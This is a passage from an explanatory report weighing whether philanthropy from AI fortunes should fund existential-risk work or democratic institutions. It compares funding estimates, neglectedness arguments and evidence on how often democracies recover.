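# Existential risk or democratic institutions: the dispute over what AI philanthropy should fund

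## The donors, the money and the two causes

The dispute over AI philanthropy is about what donors who made their fortunes in artificial intelligence, or who worry about it more than most people do, should fund. Many of them give high priority to existential risk, the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. Their critics think they neglect elections, courts, legislatures and a free press. The critics say that these institutions made the fortunes possible, and that a country that loses them in a crisis may never get them back. Defenders reply that preventing catastrophe has to come first because nothing else survives without it, that few people fund work on the worst dangers, and that democracy already has many wealthy supporters. The two sides can agree that AI is dangerous and that democracy matters, yet disagree about where additional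 money would do more good.

In September 2026, Smith (2026) put the critics' case to Alexander Berger in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the largest of the older funders of AI safety. The critics say that American democracy made this giving possible and may be falling apart, and that Coefficient isn't investing in it. Berger answered that Coefficient does spend on helping the United States flourish, but doesn't spend more because the cause is "not as neglected".

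### Two meanings of "governance"

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or breakdown of society, whether or not it is permanent. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world and then ended would be a catastrophe but not an existential one. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever remove might count as existential even if it killed few people, because the loss would be permanent. Lock-in is the usual term for a state of affairs that those in power can make permanent, or nearly so. The definition of existential risk therefore includes one kind of political failure, and part of the dispute is over how much of democracy's present trouble fits that definition.

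In this report, "democratic institutions" means elections, legislatures, courts, a lawful civil service, a free press and civil society, in their role as checks on power. "Democracy work" is donor-funded work to protect, repair or improve them, such as paying for local reporting or training election officials.

AI governance means rules and oversight for AI itself. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of these donors and their grantees, list regulation, independent auditing and export controls among the aims of AI governance. They also describe the field moving much of its effort from technical research to "policy and governance" after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Most of the money listed under that phrase doesn't go to self-government, though a reader looking at a list of grants could easily think it does.

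Some spending doesn't fit neatly under either cause. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation. The money is spent on elections in order to get rules for AI, which doesn't necessarily make the elections healthier. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is also hard to classify. Donors can improve it without making a government more democratic, since an autocracy can have plenty of it.

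### How these donors choose causes

Risk-focused donors are those who choose causes largely by how much they reduce existential or catastrophic risk. They rely on a three-part test from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the causes where a given gift does the most good. Importance is the size of the problem, neglectedness is how little money and effort it gets relative to its size, and tractability is how much of it an extra dollar or hour can solve. Together they give the marginal value of a gift, which is the good done by the next dollar and may be far from the average good done by all the dollars before it.

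Suppose that 10% more money would solve 1% of either of these invented problems:

- Problem A will kill 10 million people and gets $1 billion a year. Another $100 million saves 100,000 of them, at $1,000 a life.
- Problem B will kill 1 million people and gets $10 million a year. Another $1 million saves 10,000 of them, at $100 a life.

B is a tenth of A's size, and an extra dollar given to it saves ten times as many lives. If other donors raise B's budget to $100 million, the next 10% will cost $10 million, saving a life will cost $1,000, and B will lose its advantage. Berger made this kind of argument in reply to Smith, saying that democracy looks more like A. The same reasoning also threatens the case for funding work on AI risk, because the new fortunes may well go there. A cause chosen because almost nobody funded it has to be justified again, perhaps on other grounds, once billions arrive.

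Judging a cause's "importance" also involves a probability. Berger told Smith that Coefficient took up AI, at a time when this looked strange, because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". By this reasoning, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 80 million deaths. The result depends almost entirely on whether the chance is 1% or 0.01%, and donors have little experience to draw on in deciding. As Campos and Schiff point out, an extinction can happen only once, so grantmakers must judge their work by indirect signs, and which signs they trust depends on what they already believe about AI.

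### Where the donors came from

Concern about existential risk from AI predates the philanthropic money now in dispute. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at first to speed up the arrival of AI more capable than people. By 2005 its staff had concluded that such AI might do enormous harm, even cause human extinction, and they changed course. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford studied the same danger alongside other existential risks, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to wider public attention. A few private donors sustained this work. From very early on, some of the people who paid to study the danger also paid to build the technology. The investor Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, became the first investor in the AI company DeepMind after Yudkowsky introduced him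 to its founders.

According to Campos and Schiff, larger sums came in 2015, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute and joined other rich donors in backing OpenAI, then entirely a nonprofit. The steadier source was Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Holden Karnofsky built up its AI risk programme from 2016, and by 2023 it had made $330 million in grants to the field, more than any other funder. One $30 million grant went to OpenAI, and people in the field still argue over it. Some think it sped up the development of the AI they feared. Others answer that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, and that the grant may have led it to listen to safety concerns.

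Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly to attract donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, and Smith reported in September that it was on track to give $2 billion in 2026. That money supports a great deal of global health and animal welfare work as well as AI. In July 2026, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which picks cost-effective charities for the world's poor, to $1 billion.

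Anthropic's people come from the same circle. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, once led safety work at OpenAI and left to start the company with six others. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, its president. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism, but Dario Amodei and another co-founder, Jack Clark, have signed its best-known pledge, to give at least 10% of income to effective charities. Transformer counted nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one effective altruism conference in February 2026, more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group. Longview Philanthropy, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project all offer to advise such people on large gifts to AI safety, although the last one's name suggests democracy work. Coefficient is also Transformer's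 main funder, so some of the journalism about these donors is paid for with their money.

The OpenAI Foundation fits the label "risk-focused" less well. This nonprofit controls OpenAI and appoints its board, and its stated mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Its programmes include "AI resilience", where it overlaps with Coefficient, and using AI to fight disease. It holds roughly half of the new money, and Berger expects it to act independently, so critics overstate the case when they describe AI wealth as a single fund controlled by effective altruists.

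### How much money there is

The estimate that set off most of the discussion came from Nan Ransohoff, who works on public goods at the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools at the valuations of May 2026:

- The OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of a company worth $850 billion: about $220 billion.
- Anthropic's seven co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. Ransohoff put their joint holding at 13% of a company worth $900 billion, which makes the pledge about $90 billion.
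- Anthropic's staff had set aside shares under a generous scheme in which the company matches their gifts: about $60 billion.

That comes to $370 billion. Ransohoff then assumed that the donors would want to spend 10% a year, just above the 5–9% that foundations pay out on average, which gives $37 billion a year. The upper figure of $100 billion requires both companies to double in value and the donors to raise their rate to 15%. Americans give about $600 billion a year to charity, so the new money would add between 6% and 17%.

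Ransohoff called this napkin math, and parts of it are already out of date. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $1.5 trillion, the founders' pledges were worth $112 billion. That implies the founders together hold a little over 9% of the company, well short of 13%, but the rise in the company's value more than made up the difference.

Since May, Anthropic has also committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The announcement, *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), is dated 18 October. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value grows by half above a set baseline. The announcement mentions large gifts to nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, with workers hurt by AI as the main example. It rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. That would still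 leave room for non-partisan democracy work, though the announcement doesn't propose any.

The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns. Unlike a private foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year or publish its tax returns. "Decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary," Sarah Wolfolds of Cornell University told AFP (*From Carnegie to Claude*, 2026). Anthropic has said it will report on the fund's activities.

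Published figures for these stakes differ widely, mostly because they date from different times. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, October 2026) gives $130 billion as the current value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake, but that figure dates from the company's restructuring a year earlier. The stake was worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to a tax filing reported in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). OpenAI's latest valuation is $1.25 trillion, as reported in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

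| Stake | Date | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | October 2025 | $130 billion | Restructuring (AFP) |
| | 31 December 2025 | $167 billion | Tax filing, with share rights (EconoTimes) |
| | May 2026 | $220 billion | 26% of $850 billion (Ransohoff) |
| | November 2026 | about $325 billion | 26% of $1.25 trillion (valuation from Deutscher) |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | March 2026 | $37.8 billion | Company at $380 billion (Transformer) |
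| | May 2026 | $90 billion | Company at $900 billion (Ransohoff) |
| | November 2026 | $112 billion | Company at $1.5 trillion (Pollard) |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | November 2026 | about $75 billion | 5% of $1.5 trillion (valuation from Pollard) |

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledges and the staff scheme will together dedicate about a fifth of its shares to public benefit. Those shares are worth $300 billion at November's price. The OpenAI Foundation's $325 billion brings the total to $625 billion, which at Ransohoff's annual rate of 10% comes to a little over $60 billion a year.

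### How fast the donors will spend it

All of this wealth is on paper, and many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The 10% rate is the weakest part of the estimate. Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist and longtime critic of big philanthropy, discussed it in July 2026 in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*. Berger thought the rate was "not a crazy assumption" and the total was roughly the right order of magnitude. But the money depends on the share prices of two volatile companies, and he thought the range of outcomes was much wider than a single figure of $40 billion a year suggests. That sum is about five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending, or roughly what the American government cut from foreign aid in 2025.

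Reich thought the estimate might be wildly wrong in either direction. In earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave away only 1% or 1.5% a year, even after public campaigns to get them to give. Reich objected particularly to donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors the whole tax deduction at once but let them wait as long as they like to give the money away. The firms that run these accounts earn fees on the money that stays in them. Berger answered that the accounts pay out around 20% a year on average, far more than foundations do. Reich accepted that the industry reports a figure like this but noted that it publishes no account-by-account data, so a few donors who give quickly could raise the average even if many never give at all.

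Reich's 1% seems to apply to rich people's total wealth, while Ransohoff's 10% applies to money already meant for charity, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Reich's rate is probably the better guide for the founders for now, because they still own the shares they have pledged.

The OpenAI Foundation's record so far also supports the slow view. It gave about $41 million in 2025. In the eight months to December 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out hundreds of millions, according to the Chinese finance site 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元* (2026). Even scaled up to a full year, the approved sum is under 1% of what the foundation held at the end of 2025. But the foundation only took its present form in October 2025, and new foundations start slowly, so these figures are a weaker guide to its giving in 2030 than in 2026.

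Reich bases his argument for a much higher figure on the donors' own beliefs. If they are right that AI will surpass people within about ten years and bring either abundance or disaster, money saved for later is close to worthless, and they should spend nearly all of it soon. The rate of spending also affects the dispute between the two causes. At 1% a year, $625 billion would provide about $6 billion annually, some three times what Coefficient is on track to give in 2026, and a dollar for one cause would come out of the other. At 10%, the donors could pay for a great deal of both, and the harder problem might be finding enough good organisations to take the money.

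## How much money goes to democratic institutions, and whether they are neglected

The complaint that risk-focused donors neglect democracy predates most of the AI fortunes. In 2022 Open Philanthropy held a competition for new causes to fund, and one entrant proposed the stability of the United States. *Destabilization of the United States* (2024), a longer version posted on an effective altruism forum, argues that political polarization is pushing the country towards authoritarian rule or civil conflict, and that either would raise the risk of great-power war, reckless AI development and engineered pandemics. Instability would also hurt the donors, because a hostile government could shut down Facebook, the source of most of Open Philanthropy's money.

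The author's personal estimate of the chance of such a collapse within ten years was 60%, with 15% as the lowest reasonable figure. The essay also cites a published estimate of a 4% yearly risk of civil conflict, but that applies only if the United States counts as something between a democracy and an autocracy, and the author notes that some ratings still class it as a democracy. The author was "moderately confident" that the problem was underfunded, but had very low confidence in most of the proposed remedies.

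Similar posts followed Trump's return to office in 2025. By 2026 people who run foundations were making the complaint too. In *The Power of Freedom Philanthropy*, Reynolds and Salas-Castro (2026) argue that less than 1% of the world's roughly $900 billion in annual giving goes to freedom, democracy and civil liberties. They call this a market failure and want the share to reach 10% within a decade. Their own foundation raises money for this kind of work. In September, Smith put a narrower complaint to Berger, about Coefficient.

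These critics use "neglect" for at least three different claims:

- Democracy work gets too little money overall, counting every donor. This is Reynolds and Salas-Castro's claim.
- Risk-focused donors give it only a small part of their money. This is what Smith asked Berger about.
- Particular niches get too little, even if the total is large. Two common candidates are AI's effects on democracy and causes "upstream" of elections, such as the rules for party primaries.

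Any one of these could be true without the others, and a donor would respond to each differently.

### Counting the money in the United States

The most carefully explained estimate comes from Democracy Fund, a foundation created by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. *Field in Focus* (Griffin, Lobeck and colleagues, 2023) estimates that American foundations spent $2.7–3.4 billion a year on democracy in 2021–22, up from about $2 billion a year in 2017–18.

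They couldn't just add up grants. Candid, a nonprofit that compiles data on foundation giving, had $3.5 billion of democracy grants on record for 2017–18 but only $1.7 billion for 2021–22. Much of that apparent collapse came from slow tax filings and a database that Candid hadn't fully updated. So Griffin and colleagues worked forward from the earlier period:

1. They checked Candid's records against the internal records of 12 foundations and found that Candid had missed 20% of the money on average. If it missed as much everywhere, the true total for 2017–18 was about $4.3 billion.
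2. They asked foundations what they had spent in 2021–22. Among those that answered, giving had grown by an estimated 61% in four years.
3. Applying that growth to the whole field gives $6.9 billion over two years, or about $3.4 billion a year.

The lower estimate assumes that funders outside the sample had half the undercount and half the growth of those in it. Both estimates depend on a survey that fewer than half of the foundations answered, and growing funders may have been more eager to reply. The estimates also leave out individual donors, foundations that entered the field after 2018, and gifts to the type of nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some partisan work.

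The choice of definition affects the total more than any of this. For the years around 2018, Inside Philanthropy's *What's Going On With Philanthropy for U.S. Democracy* (2021) gives about $280 million a year, a seventh of Griffin and colleagues' figure. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Much Is Philanthropy Spending Toward a More Perfect Union?* (2024) reports that a newer database, the Democracy Hub, has about $5 billion for 2018 and $9.7 billion for 2022. The Hub covers 4,500 nonprofits and 30,000 funders, according to the *Democracy Hub Overview* by Impala, the technology company that built it with a network of democracy donors. It includes individual donors and projects to bring Americans together across political divides. It also includes grants by fiscal sponsors, which receive money on behalf of small projects, so it may count some dollars twice.

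Estimates of even a single donor's giving differ by source. The Hub estimates that the Ford Foundation gave $1.2 billion to democracy in the five years to 2022. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations focus their attentions on saving democracy* uses Candid data and puts Ford's giving at $635 million over an earlier four-year period. The Ford Foundation itself reports a little over $1 billion in ten years from its Civic Engagement and Government programme.

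Foundations don't agree on what to call democracy funding. Only a few hundred used the word "democracy" to describe their grants in their tax forms for 2023, while thousands funded things like election protection, government accountability or independent media, according to a 2026 analysis in Nonprofit Quarterly.

The $3.4 billion figure is too high as a measure of funding for courts, elections and legislatures, because Griffin and colleagues also count categories such as racial justice, the census and civic education. In the 2,403 grants they examined from 12 foundations, worth $1.1 billion in total, racial and social justice and public participation on particular issues received the most money. Voting rights, voter engagement and election administration received less, although more of the foundations in their survey funded them.

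### Democracy aid after the 2025 cuts

Until 2025 the American government spent about as much on democracy abroad as American foundations spent on it at home. Carnegie Endowment's *Does U.S. Democracy Aid Have a Future?* (2025) puts the government's budget for this at roughly $3 billion in 2024. About 90% went through the State Department and USAID, then the main American aid agency. The rest went through the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a grantmaker that depends on Congress for money. The budget supported election commissions, human rights groups, independent media and training for judges, among other things. The Trump administration froze foreign aid in January 2025 and then dismantled USAID.

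Reports of the cuts give different percentages because they cover different programmes. ONE's *US aid cuts are damaging democracy* reports that the government ended 97% of USAID's democracy, human rights and governance portfolio and over half of the State Department's related programmes. Devex's *How US aid cuts have hit the ballot box* gives a loss of nearly 70% across all American programmes of this kind. ONE also gives a total of more than $14 billion, which must include several years of promised money because the whole annual budget was only about $3 billion.

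The National Endowment for Democracy (NED), which had been giving about $286 million a year to civil society groups, survived and won its 2025 funding in court, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). In June, Youngs and Carothers (2026) found in *Post-U.S. International Democracy Support* that the State Department also still had some money for supporting democracy but had barely begun to explain how it would spend it.

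Other governments haven't made up the difference. Youngs and Carothers report that France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden have all cut democracy aid since early 2025. The European Commission, long the largest source of such aid in Europe, proposes to end its separate budget for democracy and human rights and spread the work across other programmes. Foundations such as Ford and Open Society still give abroad, but few new ones have joined them.

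Nearly half of the organisations that the Global Democracy Coalition surveyed had relied on American money for at least half of their budgets. Many have laid off staff and some have closed, so democracy aid abroad is the clearest case of neglect in the figures. A new donor in 2023 would mostly have been looking for projects that governments had passed over, whereas one in 2026 can choose among groups that recently had staff, local partners and a record of work, and that lost their funding for reasons that had little to do with their quality. Some of them were probably funded because of American diplomatic interests, so a donor wouldn't want to fund them all. But most complaints about AI philanthropy are about democracy in the United States, where none of this aid was spent.

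### AI safety and election campaigns

Figures for AI safety are smaller and less complete. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy gave $330 million up to 2023, an average of about $40 million a year from 2016. Spending has risen quickly since then. Coefficient's technical AI safety team gave out $140 million in 2025. Early that year, Coefficient provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. If it also provided more than half of the money for technical work, all donors together gave less than $280 million to that work in 2025.

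This leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety research, as well as AI governance, for which there is no comparable total. The $1 billion that the OpenAI Foundation approved in 2026 doesn't help much with an estimate either, because it covers medical research as well as AI resilience.

Campaign spending is far larger. Barack Obama's re-election campaign spent $1.1 billion in 2012, and Kamala Harris's campaign and its allies raised about $2 billion in 2024. This money isn't usually considered democracy work, because campaigns spend it to win and any benefit to democratic institutions is a side effect. But a donor who sees one party as the main threat to those institutions may count gifts to its opponents as defending democracy, and by that count the field is much less neglected.

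| Spending | Years | Amount | What the figure leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US philanthropy for democracy work, narrow count | 2014–18 | $280 million a year | All donors except foundations; much related work | Inside Philanthropy |
| The same, middle estimate | 2021–22 | $2.7–3.4 billion a year | Individual donors; newer foundations | Griffin and colleagues |
| The same, broad count | 2022 | $9.7 billion | Little, but may count some dollars twice | The Chronicle of Philanthropy |
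| US government democracy aid, before the cuts | 2024 | about $3 billion | Everything inside the United States | Carnegie Endowment |
| The same, after the cuts | 2025–26 | at least about $0.3 billion, if NED keeps its 2024 level | Whatever the State Department still spends | Global Democracy Coalition |
| AI safety and AI governance | 2016–23 | about $40 million a year | Every donor except Open Philanthropy | Campos and Schiff |
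| Technical AI safety | 2025 | $140 million | AI governance; other donors; AI companies | Coefficient Giving |
| One presidential campaign | 2012 | $1.1 billion | Outside groups; all other races | Obama campaign total |
| | 2024 | about $2 billion | The other side; all other races | Harris campaign and allies |
| Risk-focused donors' democracy work | 2026 | no separate total | Coefficient's whole budget is about $2 billion | Smith |

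### Whether democracy work is short of money overall

Griffin and colleagues calculate that even their high estimate of funding for democracy, $3.4 billion, was only 0.7% of American giving in 2022. Reynolds and Salas-Castro compare the same $3.4 billion with $88 billion for education. These comparisons make democracy look less well funded than it is, because the $3.4 billion covers only foundations, while total American giving includes $144 billion for religion, much of it from ordinary churchgoers. The $3.4 billion is about 3% of the roughly $110 billion that American foundations gave in 2024. The Democracy Hub's count, which includes individual donors, puts democracy's share of all American giving in 2022 at about 2%.

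A cause's share of giving is a poor guide to the marginal value of a gift, so a small share doesn't prove that democratic institutions are neglected. Schools and hospitals have to maintain buildings and pay large staffs, while a lawsuit over voting rules costs far less. Taxpayers also fund courts, legislatures and election offices, and the table doesn't include that money.

Democracy work is well funded compared with work on existential risk from AI. American foundations were spending roughly ten to 25 times as much on it in 2021–22 as donors gave to technical AI safety in 2025. Even by the narrowest count of democracy funding, it received about seven times Open Philanthropy's average yearly spending on AI.

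The trend is less clear. Beaty (2026), in *We will not be intimidated into silence*, reports that foundation support for democracy tripled between 2016 and 2020 in Candid's data, then fell by a third in 2021. Candid's analyst didn't know why. The gaps that Griffin and colleagues found in Candid's recent records might explain part of the fall. Since then, Open Society has pledged $300 million over five years, the MacArthur Foundation $100 million and Ford an extra $60 million. In Democracy Fund's (2025) surveys of 337 funders, most of those asked about 2026 expected to give at least as much as in 2025. Complete figures for this period won't be available for several years.

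Some critics compare this money with what opponents spend. *Year-over-year investments in and against democracy* (2025), by the foundation watchdog NCRP, reports that pro-democracy giving rose from $2.5 billion in 2017 to $3.2 billion in 2021, while giving to groups it considers anti-democratic rose from $336 million to $813 million. The ratio fell from more than seven to one to about four to one. NCRP classified the groups itself, and many would reject the anti-democratic label.

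*Destabilization of the United States* gives a far gloomier estimate of $278 spent on the culture war for every dollar spent on reducing polarization, or ten to one at best. That calculation compares a small part of democracy work with a very large category of political conflict, and it assumes that much of what federal candidates put out feeds the culture war. In 2024 the author added that any update should include Democracy Fund's estimate of around $6 billion over two years. Heavy spending by opponents is mainly a reason to think the problem is hard, and it doesn't show that few people are working on it.

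The numbers therefore don't support the claim that democracy work in the United States is short of money overall. It might still deserve more, but that depends on whether the danger is as great as the critics think and what donations can do about it. The claim has been much stronger for work abroad since 2025.

### How much risk-focused donors give

In answering Smith, Berger more or less concedes that democracy is a small part of Coefficient's giving. There is no separate total to check this against. If a tenth of Coefficient's 2026 budget went to democracy work, which is a generous guess, that would be $200 million, or about 6% of what American foundations were spending on it in 2021–22.

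A count of charitable grants would also leave out these donors' political donations. Moskovitz has been a prominent donor to the Democratic Party, and people who regard that as defending democracy will think such a count overstates how much risk-focused donors neglect it.

AI philanthropy probably does give little to democratic institutions, but that isn't much of a criticism by itself. Donors who look for neglected causes would say they are applying their method correctly when they give little to a crowded one. The critics need to show either that the cause is less crowded than it looks or that it is important enough to fund more despite the crowding.

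The new fortunes make it harder to use today's figures to defend or attack the share of giving that goes to democracy. If they produce $60 billion a year, 5% of that would be $3 billion, about as much as American foundations were spending on democracy in 2021–22. Even a small share could therefore double the field's funding. Nonprofit Quarterly's analysis raises the question of whether democracy groups are ready to take in more money without becoming more fragmented. AI safety has a similar bottleneck, with perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers in the field. The analysis also notes that the largest existing foundations could give more. Many of them pay out close to the legal minimum of 5% of their assets a year.

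### The case that an extra dollar adds little

In early 2026, *Half the World Is Trying to Promote Democracy; Shouldn’t EAs Help Animals?*, by the American animal advocate Alene, objected to effective altruists making democracy their top priority. Alene often comes across protests to save American democracy within a few blocks of home, and has relatives and former classmates who are preoccupied with it too. To Alene, democracy seems "one of the least neglected causes I can imagine". Alene argues that hardly anyone works on the suffering of farmed animals and that effective altruists are a large part of the few who do, so moving them to democracy would greatly reduce that work while adding little to an already huge effort.

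This argument is about what a donor gives up as well as adds, and it applies easily to AI safety. Moving a few hundred million dollars from technical AI safety to democracy work would increase democracy funding modestly, but it could remove most of the philanthropic funding for technical AI safety.

Tobias Häberli, replying to Alene's post, thought democracy was also fairly hard to improve, because people have wanted stable democracies for centuries and have probably found most of the easy ways to protect them. Häberli rejected the argument that democracy should come first because other good work depends on it, since that work also depends on food, water and the internet. Häberli added that losing democracy would have been about as terrible ten years ago, so a large rise in the chance of losing it is what could justify making it a new priority. Häberli thought the chance had probably risen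 but was still relatively small.

Others on the forum had made a similar point in 2025 about lawsuits against the administration. Suing seemed to them one of the few useful things to fund, but many American lawyers already wanted to do it, and neither talent nor money seemed scarce. A donor who wanted to fund more lawsuits would have to find a particular case that nobody was taking.

The foreign aid figures are an exception, because governments that used to fund this work have stopped. For the United States, though, I expect a critic would find the argument uncomfortable.

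 Foundation money for democracy there has grown, and so has the number of people working on it.

### The reply that totals tell donors little

The critics' best answer is that total funding includes both good and bad projects. If one kind of work gets $20 million a year and could use $60 million, the billions that donors spend on other kinds don't make an extra dollar for it less useful. Existing funding lowers the value of an extra dollar only if earlier donors found the best projects first.

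A commenter named Kes made a version of this reply to Alene, arguing that effective altruists needn't bring much money to a crowded cause because they can help existing donors spend theirs better. Kes's example was Giving Green, which recommends climate charities and has directed $56 million to them. Kes thought most of that money came from people outside effective altruism. Power for Democracies is trying to do the same for democracy. Such advice costs little compared with the money it might redirect, so it could be worth funding even if the field already has plenty of money.

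There is some evidence that democracy donors don't allocate their money very well. In the Democracy Hub's data for 2018–22, the average grant was $133,000 but the median was only $15,000, so a small number of large grants make up most of the money. Griffin and colleagues found that only 23% of several foundations' 2021–22 grants ran for more than two years, and under 10% for more than three. In Democracy Fund's later surveys, funders overwhelmingly agreed that money has usually come too late in the election cycle.

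None of this proves that the best projects lack funding. A small local group may need only $15,000, and a late grant may still pay for something useful. The difficulty of measuring results also weakens the reply, though its supporters don't always admit this. Kristin Goss, a Duke University scholar who studies these foundations, told Beaty that the effect of democracy grants is "really hard to measure". If experienced funders can't tell which projects work best, newcomers from AI may not be able to either.

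### AI's effects on democracy, and causes upstream of elections

When Griffin and colleagues asked 53 foundations in 2023 which areas most needed more attention, 38% chose media policy and misinformation, 36% election administration and 28% journalism. Only two mentioned AI or algorithms, both as write-in answers. Each foundation could name up to three areas, so the answers rank funders' concerns but don't show that any area is short of money. Of the foundations that reported their grants, 59% already funded work on misinformation or media policy.

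The best evidence on whether AI's effects on democracy are neglected comes from interviews. *AI and Democracy* (Shevin, Born and Kirby, 2026) draws on conversations with 40 funders, researchers and advocates in 2025. When asked about "the field", several asked what field that was. One described a "missing middle". People who expect AI to change everything mostly work on existential risk, while people who work on fairness and present harms mostly doubt that AI is very capable. That leaves few people to ask, for example, how democracy would work if most people lost their jobs to AI, or how to stop a government from using AI to entrench itself.

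The interview study explains well why both sides might neglect the niche, but it gives no spending totals. Fewer than 10% of those interviewed prioritized runaway superintelligence, so the sample leans away from the existential-risk camp. The Packard Foundation, which commissioned the interviews, also employs two of the authors. One technology funder disagreed with the others and thought there was "definitely a field now".

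Funding for work on upstream causes is slightly better documented. *Destabilization of the United States* recommends changing the rules that reward extreme candidates, for instance with ranked-choice voting, open primaries or districts that elect several members, and using ballot initiatives to bypass legislators who benefit from the present rules. Candid's *Philanthropy and U.S. democracy since 2016* reports that policy, advocacy and systems reform fell from 20% of democracy funding in 2013–16 to 11% in 2017–20. Griffin and colleagues found that only a minority of foundations funded campaign finance or government reform in 2021–22, and that none of the 12 newest funders did.

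Reform's share of democracy funding fell between Candid's two periods, but spending on reform still rose if total democracy funding grew by more than about 80%. Candid's reform category also covers more than electoral rules. Still, newer donors mainly funded work on voting, racial justice and misinformation, and few funded work on electoral rules.

Of the three claims of neglect, the one about niches is the most useful to a new donor, though the data behind it are limited. The data modestly support the claim for upstream reform, but for AI's effects on democracy there is little evidence beyond the interviews. Both niches look small enough that one large AI donor could end their neglect within a year or two. The field's own members ask "What field?", so it could probably use tens of millions of dollars well before it could use billions.

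## Whether democratic institutions can be rebuilt after they fail

When told that democracy already has plenty of donors, critics of AI philanthropy reply that a democracy that falls may never come back, while most neglected problems will still be there for later donors to work on. On an effective altruism forum in 2025, one supporter of democracy work wrote that democracy can fail "in an irreversible way" and is therefore more urgent than global health or animal welfare. If that's right, there is a case for funding democracy work now even if the same money would do more visible good elsewhere this year.

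### Why captured institutions might stay captured

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions depend on one another. Judges need officials to carry out their rulings, reporters need judges to protect them from the government, and voters need reporters to tell them what the government has done.
2. A government that captures one institution can therefore use it against the others.
3. Captured institutions protect the people who captured them. Judges and officials who owe their jobs to a ruling party often stay in office after it loses an election, and they can obstruct its successors.
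4. Trust takes longer to restore than laws do. People who have learned to see the courts as partisan may go on seeing them that way under an honest government.
5. Preventing capture is therefore cheaper than repairing the damage.

Poland is a good example of the first three steps. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the Law and Justice party (PiS) took over the country's Constitutional Tribunal after winning power in 2015. PiS refused to seat judges whom the outgoing government had appointed and gave their places to loyalists. A law of January 2016 let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio, and dozens of journalists and editors soon lost their jobs or resigned under pressure. After PiS lost its majority in 2023, the Tribunal obstructed the new government's attempts to free public broadcasting from party control.

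If reformers in this position follow the law, loyalists can hold them up for years. If they break it to remove the loyalists quickly, they weaken the rule of law and set a precedent for the next government that wants to ignore the law.

Bianchi and colleagues use Sri Lanka as their example for the fourth step. Mahinda Rajapaksa spent ten years as president weakening the courts and persecuting journalists. Maithripala Sirisena beat him in 2015 and promised to repair the damage, but Rajapaksa's allies still filled the institutions that needed reform, and the public trusted the government too little for new norms to take hold. In 2018 Sirisena himself tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister, and a year later Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency.

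Sri Lanka's later history makes it a weaker example, though. Protests and mass resignations from the government drove the brother out in 2022. In 2025, seven years after its institutions had seemed too hollow to rebuild, the country had the highest democracy score in its history, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026).

The fifth step also doesn't follow from the first four alone. Even if repair is expensive, prevention may not be worth the money when failure is unlikely. Suppose $1 billion would halve a country's chance of losing its democracy, and that rebuilding would cost $20 billion. If the chance is 20%, the donor saves $2 billion in expected repairs. If it's 2%, the donor saves only $200 million. These invented figures leave out what people suffer while democracy is gone, which would favour prevention. But they show that the critics need evidence about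 both how likely democracies are to fail and how hard it is for them to recover.

### How often countries have recovered

*When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) has the most thorough count of recoveries. It uses data from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, for which more than 4,000 scholars and country experts rate political systems. V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and covers the quality of elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association.

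The count depends on a few definitions:

- Autocratization is a fall of at least 0.10 on the index. It includes coups and foreign occupations as well as gradual backsliding.
- The fall ends when the score stays flat for five years or clearly starts to rise.
- A turnaround is a fall followed by a rise of at least 0.10 that begins within five years of the fall's end.

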